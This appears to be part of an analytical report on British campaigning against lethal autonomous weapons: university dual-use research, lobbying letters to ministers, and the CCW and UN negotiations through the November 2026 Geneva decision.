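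None of the 13 universities had a research ethics policy that mentioned autonomous weapons or military research. Griffiths and colleagues asked universities to sign the Future of Life pledge, set up their own safeguards for dual-use research, and include the risks of AI and autonomous technology in their ethics policies. They also called for a public database of funding and projects, regular reports on sensitive work, and for academics to help draft new laws.

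### How the universities responded

The students sent more than 15 freedom of information requests but received no full answers. Four institutions had not replied after three months. Cranfield, citing cost, refused to give details of its funding for autonomous systems. Manchester disclosed that its electrical engineering department had received £106,681 from the missile company MBDA in 2020–21, but not what the money was for.

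Four universities denied any involvement. Southampton said it had always refused to design or develop weapons, and Cambridge protested "in the strongest terms", pointing out that its work on robot swarms had humanitarian uses. Two departments at Strathclyde said they did no work involving the direct or indirect manufacture of autonomous weapons or their components, and Manchester said that, to the best of its knowledge, the same was broadly true of its own work. These denials do not really contradict the study, because they concerned what the universities made, and Griffiths and colleagues were worried about what a partner or later buyer might do with the results. They accepted that none of the research at these four universities was primarily intended for autonomous weapons.

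At Edinburgh, the Student Council passed a motion in January 2021 and the students' association signed the pledge. The university refused to sign in March, after its College of Science and Engineering objected that much of the research was dual-use. The university later told the campaign that it intended to adopt a policy on autonomous weapons.

Andrés Sánchez found the college's objection unconvincing, given the university's military partnerships and its lack of an adequate ethics policy. But the college had a point, because a university that signs the pledge can't easily know which dual-use projects would break it. UCL was the only one of the 13 to have signed, and Griffiths and colleagues still criticised it for two projects with defence partners, one on airport security sensors and the other on training doctoral students in photonics.

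Individual academics were more open to discussion. One Cambridge roboticist welcomed the campaign and did not actively support autonomous weapons, but would consider working with organisations connected to such weapons if that kept the research funded. Griffiths and colleagues reasonably saw this as a reason for a university-wide policy, so that researchers would not have to choose between their principles and funding.

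In October 2022 the UK Campaign wrote to the heads of all 13 institutions to ask for better safeguards. Few replied.

### Does dual-use research lead to weapons?

Research on object recognition can help both driverless cars to avoid pedestrians and weapons to find people. Healy reported that campaigners acknowledged this ambiguity when they launched the universities programme. Griffiths and colleagues also cautioned that they were not inferring that every listed project was contributing to autonomous weapons.

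Research with a possible use in autonomous weapons would contribute to one only if a developer obtained it, found it useful for selecting or attacking targets, and decided to build a weapon without adequate human control. The study gives good evidence about the subject of each project and often about who was involved, but it does not trace any of the 65 projects to a weapon. A military partner makes the later steps more likely, though not certain. Thales, for example, planned to apply its research with Bristol to railways and search and rescue as well as to low-level flight.

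Burt's distinction between critical functions and the rest would have made the grading more useful. The Edinburgh signal-processing project would stay near the top, while Imperial's airflow software and a £3.2 million Cranfield project, mainly on the wheels and running gear of combat vehicles, would rank lower. Projects in the middle would still be hard to grade. Researchers at Birmingham, for example, were developing radar that can tell drones from birds, which could protect an airport or a town under attack but could also guide an automatic gun.

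A university that refused to work with arms companies would deny them its staff, laboratories and unpublished results, which matters most for specialised work such as target tracking. It would do little to keep general advances in machine vision out of weapons, because a contract clause binds only the funder who signs it and anyone can read a published paper. Burt himself observed that civilian research, mostly by technology companies and car makers, has more influence on military AI than military-funded research. Griffiths and colleagues partly accepted these limits when they argued that universities' policies were not enough and that states needed to agree a treaty.

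### A duty to contribute to defence

Campaigners also have to answer people who think universities ought to do military research. Times Higher Education's *Defence work a ‘fundamental responsibility’ of universities* (2026) covers a blog post by Anthony Finkelstein, president of City St George's, University of London, and a former chief scientific adviser for national security. Finkelstein respected colleagues' moral reservations about defence work but thought they misunderstood the world as it is, citing Russian aggression, cyberattacks and instability in the Middle East and Africa. He wanted universities to work closely with the armed forces and defence companies and to prepare students for defence jobs.

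This is a strong reply to anyone who wants universities to give up military research altogether. Griffiths and colleagues came close to that view when they wrote that too much military influence draws universities away from humanitarian aims and encourages the use of force. The civil clauses that Manthorpe Rizatepe admired would end military research at universities entirely. If Britain needs armed forces, somebody has to do their research, and universities have skills that the government can't easily find elsewhere.

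Finkelstein's argument is a much weaker reply to the Future of Life pledge. A university could help to defend the country in many ways and still refuse to work on weapons that select and attack people by themselves, just as a scientist can support the army and oppose chemical weapons. Finkelstein was writing about defence research in general and did not discuss autonomous weapons. He also said that such research must engage with ethical and legal questions, which is close to what the UK Campaign was asking universities to do. The disagreement is over whether a country needs autonomous weapons for its defence, and a general duty to contribute does not settle that.

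### SGR's university campaign in 2025

SGR has since employed Laura Shewan to campaign on the militarisation of science education. In *Disciplining dissent*, Shewan (2025) argued that universities short of money were turning to arms companies for income and graduate jobs, and were becoming harsher towards students who objected. Glasgow, Loughborough and Heriot-Watt had agreed to monitor student societies' social media for signs of protest at careers fairs, and Cardiff had moved a fair online at BAE Systems' request. There had also been successes. After a vote by staff and students in May 2025, King's College, Cambridge, promised to withdraw £2.2 million from arms companies by the end of the year.

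The article does not mention autonomous weapons or artificial intelligence. Shewan objected to the arms industry's place in universities, whatever it makes, and much of the protest the article describes was about the war in Gaza. That objection is close to the concern with military funding that first led SGR to write about robots in 2007. An agreement to stop investing in arms companies or to keep them out of careers fairs might reduce their influence on a university, but it would not stop the university's laboratories from working on autonomous weapons.

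## Lobbying on the UN talks, and how the UK and other states responded

In its November 2018 briefing, SGR asked the British government to support a ban on autonomous weapons. The timing was good, because states met in Geneva that month to decide how the CCW talks should continue. But SGR seems to have put more effort into publicity than into lobbying. In its 19 November email to supporters, *News from SGR* (2018), SGR linked to a media release and an article in New Scientist but did not ask anyone to write to ministers or MPs.

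The same email announced that SGR had joined 41 other European organisations in warning that the EU Defence Fund, a large new fund for military technology, would speed up an international arms race and make killer robots more likely. The fund was a sensible target, since the EU could refuse to pay for a weapon without waiting for a treaty. But SGR was badly placed to influence it because Britain had already voted to leave the EU.

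Leading SGR figures also made recommendations to the incoming British government in June 2024. The summary in SGR's *Security and disarmament* lists climate change, energy, military policy and AI among the subjects, but does not mention autonomous weapons. SGR's clearest direct approach to ministers about these weapons was a letter it signed as a member of the UK Campaign.

### The letter of November 2020

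By then the Geneva talks had produced 11 guiding principles, which states endorsed in November 2019. The principles affirm, for example, that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. They are not binding and do not prohibit any weapon. The British government thought existing law was "more than sufficient" and suggested that states compile examples of good practice.

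On 20 November 2020 the UK Campaign wrote to the defence secretary, Ben Wallace. Stuart Parkinson signed for SGR, as did representatives of nine other organisations, the campaign's coordinator, and Amnesty students from six universities. The letter was conciliatory (Article 36, *Letter to the UK government*). The signatories praised a British working paper that gave responsibility and human dignity as the reasons for keeping control over weapons, although the government had said the paper was not formal policy.

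They disagreed with the government about when people should exercise that control. They worried that British officials put too much weight on a weapon's research and development and too little on decisions in battle. They wanted rules requiring armed forces to control where a weapon operates, for how long and against which targets. They also thought examples of good practice should help states write new rules but not replace those rules.

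The signatories asked what humanitarian benefits the government expected from automating parts of targeting, and what evidence it had for them. They also asked whether policy had changed. Twelve days earlier General Sir Nick Carter, the head of the armed forces, had told Sky News that Britain might one day have an army of 120,000, including 30,000 robots. The signatories thought this conflicted with the Ministry of Defence's statement that it had no intention of developing weapons that operate without human intervention. The conflict is less clear than they suggested, because Carter was talking about "autonomous platforms", which could include robots that carry supplies and do not choose targets.

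A joint unit of the defence and foreign ministries replied to the letter on 4 January 2021. According to Article 36, the officials agreed that international discussions should focus on human control and that the subject needed careful study. Their only answer on the benefits was their general claim about compliance with the laws of war, and they still opposed a treaty. The letter maintained a working relationship with officials but did not change the government's position.

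### From "no intention" to "context-appropriate human involvement"

During 2021 the government changed how it described its policy. It had previously told Parliament that Britain "does not possess fully autonomous weapons systems and has no intention of developing them". Ministers now promised that the armed forces would keep "context-appropriate human involvement" when using lethal force. The coalition's steering committee complained about the change in *The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robot's letter to Government* (2021), which it sent to Wallace on 3 December.

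They called the new promise "highly caveated". It covered how the armed forces would use weapons, whereas the old statement covered which weapons Britain would develop. "Involvement" is also a weaker requirement than control, and "context-appropriate" let the government decide how much involvement was enough. An engineer who chose the target profile months before an attack was involved in it in some sense. In its June 2022 policy on military AI, the ministry explained that human involvement could mean real-time supervision or limits set in advance.

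The old statement, however, had promised less than it seemed to, because no existing weapon met the ministry's definition of an autonomous system. The new promise at least covered weapons that were technically possible. It was also reasonable for the amount of human control to depend on the setting, as Enemark later argued. The main weakness was that the government set no minimum level of control. The campaigners asked whether a person would always be in the loop when the armed forces decided to use lethal force, and the new wording left that unclear.

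The 2021 letter was also firmer than the one SGR had signed a year earlier. The campaigners asked Britain to support a two-part treaty like the coalition's, including the prohibition on targeting people. They wanted the government to disclose the military research it funded at universities and to promise that the results would never be used in lethal autonomous weapons. They also asked Britain to keep working for a treaty whatever happened at the CCW's Review Conference, a larger five-yearly meeting due to open ten days later.

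### The failed Review Conference of 2021

The proposal the campaigners had in mind was in a draft report by the Belgian chair of the Group of Governmental Experts. The draft divided autonomous weapons into those that states should consider unacceptable and those that they should regulate, and proposed that the group start negotiating an instrument in 2022. The delegations removed these parts on the last day of the group's meeting. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* blamed a small group of states that included the United States, Russia, India and the UK.

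The coalition's account does not show which state objected to which passage. But if it is accurate about Britain, the government was helping to block the mandate that British campaigners had just asked it to support.

The Review Conference, from 13 to 17 December, made no more progress. States extended the talks for a year, with ten days of meetings. According to the United Nations (2022), the group was to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking existing CCW protocols into account as examples. A measure could be a treaty or just advice for commanders. Stop Killer Robots said the result fell "shockingly short" of what the world needed.

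Supporters of a treaty fared no better in 2022. In July ten states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, proposed a route to a new CCW protocol, but the experts' report contained no prohibitions or rules. When the annual meeting in November ran out of time without an agreement, delegates continued informally, and Russia insisted that campaigners leave the room. Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far* describes the CCW as a failed forum by this stage.

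### The move to the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so it offered a way around the consensus rule. In October 2022 the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt read a statement there on behalf of 70 states, the largest group from different regions to have spoken together on the subject. They called for internationally agreed rules and limits that combined prohibitions with regulation. The coalition's two-part treaty had the same structure, but the states did not commit themselves to a binding treaty.

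A year later a group of states put forward the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2023 the British section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a member of the UK Campaign, wrote to the prime minister and the defence secretary. The letter, *United Nations General Assembly Resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023), asked Britain to co-sponsor and vote for the resolution. Taniel Yusef signed the letter for WILPF's British section alone, so it isn't evidence of lobbying by SGR.

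The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted the resolution on 1 November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly then passed it by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. Ten fewer states took part in the second vote, which helps explain the lower total in favour. Britain voted in favour.

In the resolution, the Assembly expressed concern about autonomous weapons and asked the secretary-general to collect the views of states and others, but it did not start negotiations. This made the resolution easy to support, since a government could vote for it and still oppose a treaty. The secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had gone much further that autumn by asking states to finish negotiating a binding instrument by 2026.

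In early 2024, members and friends of the UK Campaign wrote to the government about Israel's use of AI in Gaza. They asked Britain to stop supplying arms to Israel, to explain how it kept British intelligence out of Israeli targeting systems, and to work for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It is unclear from WILPF UK's *Open Letter* whether SGR signed, because it names no individual signatories.

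The campaigners' main example was Habsora, a system that uses machine learning to recommend targets. A former Israeli chief of staff had described a machine that produced 100 targets in a day. Israeli officials said that a person always supervised the process, but the campaigners feared that people would accept recommendations they had no time to check. This is a serious concern about human control, but not a strong argument for the coalition's treaty, which would still allow much of this practice because people decide whether to attack the targets Habsora recommends.

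### Why Britain preferred Geneva

Meanwhile, in November 2023, states had given the CCW's experts the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The experts would therefore draft the substance of possible rules while governments continued to disagree about whether those rules would be binding. A Dutch statement, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, called the mandate "a carefully crafted formula". The group was to report by the end of 2026.

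The new Labour government raised campaigners' hopes in September 2024, when the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told the General Assembly that armed forces were using AI "without agreed rules" and promised that Britain would lead again. Asked a month later whether the government supported a treaty, a defence minister avoided the question and replied that Britain was working constructively on the CCW's mandate.

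Britain then helped to lead a joint statement at UN consultations in New York in May 2025. The statement described the CCW as the world's best chance of an agreement on these weapons. Richard Moyes, managing director of Article 36, thought its real purpose was to stop states from taking the subject away from Geneva (Moyes, 2025, *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*).

Britain has a good case for preferring the CCW. Russia, the United States and other military powers take part in it, and a treaty that they refused to join might do little to limit the weapons most likely to matter. But each of them can block an agreement there. UNA-UK reported similar criticism from a meeting at Westminster in 2025, where speakers called the CCW inadequate and urged Britain to side with Austria, Ireland, Mexico and Costa Rica. The Strategic Defence Review that year had warned that Britain's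 competitors were unlikely to follow common ethical standards, which could be a reason either to want binding rules or to doubt that they would work.

On 5 September 2025, 42 states declared at the CCW that the draft elements were ready for formal negotiations. Brazil led the group, which included France and Germany. (Moyes counted 14 NATO members, but his own list has 16.) Britain did not join. Its preference for Geneva can't explain this, because the 42 were asking for negotiations there, on a text that British diplomats had helped to discuss. The text did not even include the ban on targeting people that Article 36 wanted.

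Moyes put the silence down to anxious officials and a lack of political direction. Britain may also have feared that a premature push would provoke a veto and end the talks. Moyes thought Russia, the United States or another state was likely to block negotiations, but that risk did not deter France or Germany. At the First Committee that October, the United Kingdom (2025) welcomed the group's "significant progress" and did not mention a treaty. Six days earlier, Stop Killer Robots (2025) had told the same committee that states must urgently start to negotiate one.

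### The experts' report of September 2026

More states came to support negotiations over the next year. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 that were ready by August to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. On 4 September the experts adopted their report by consensus. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it the following week at a meeting to prepare for the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of the discussion at that meeting.

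The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapons system is and affirms that the laws of war apply. It calls for human judgement and control to ensure that attacks comply with those laws, and for users to be able to understand a weapon's likely effects in different circumstances. It also covers accountability and ways to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life. The report is much more substantial than the 11 principles of 2019 and includes several of the things the UK Campaign had asked Britain for in 2020.

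The states had not agreed on what to do with the report. Austria complained that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs and made fundamental changes at the last minute. It wanted the Review Conference to authorise negotiations on a protocol, and warned that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to decide for itself how to exercise human control.

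Britain's delegate praised the report, called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the work and looked forward to a new mandate that built on the results. The delegate wanted a way forward that had broad support and preserved the consensus, but did not say whether states should start to negotiate or whether the result should be binding. Britain could hardly preserve consensus with Russia while insisting on something Russia rejected.

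### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to an AFP report in Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The coalition counted 130 in favour and about a dozen opposed, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). The coalition's count may include some states outside the CCW, which has 128 parties.

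Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates talked informally instead. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting that it be a binding protocol. Both had been among the 42 states ready to negotiate a year earlier, but they still did not agree on a treaty.

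The best evidence of what Britain did that week is second-hand. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that two EU diplomats had told Politico that Britain resisted binding rules, along with the United States, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel. The diplomats were anonymous and may have wanted others to share the blame for a weak result. But their account fits Britain's refusal to join the 42 states and its careful silence on the subject in September.

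Negotiators announced a deal at 4.30am on Saturday 21 November. States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law, but left open whether it will be legally binding. The Group of Governmental Experts will report back in 2028. Austria, Brazil, Belgium and Ireland had softened their demands in the final hours because, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico, they were afraid of leaving with nothing.

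Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the decision a "significant achievement", though she accepted that people could see the glass as half empty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said states had merely agreed to keep talking while the weapons enabled atrocities.

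The mandate still goes further than the earlier ones. The experts were to work on "possible measures" in 2021 and on elements of an instrument in 2023, and they now have to work on the instrument itself, with a deadline. The verb "elaborate" means less than it might seem to, because states also used it in 2021 and achieved very little. A diplomat at the talks told AFP that a protocol "remains a possibility". It would become binding law under the CCW only if Russia and the United States stopped objecting by 2028 and Britain accepted a treaty that it has so far avoided supporting.
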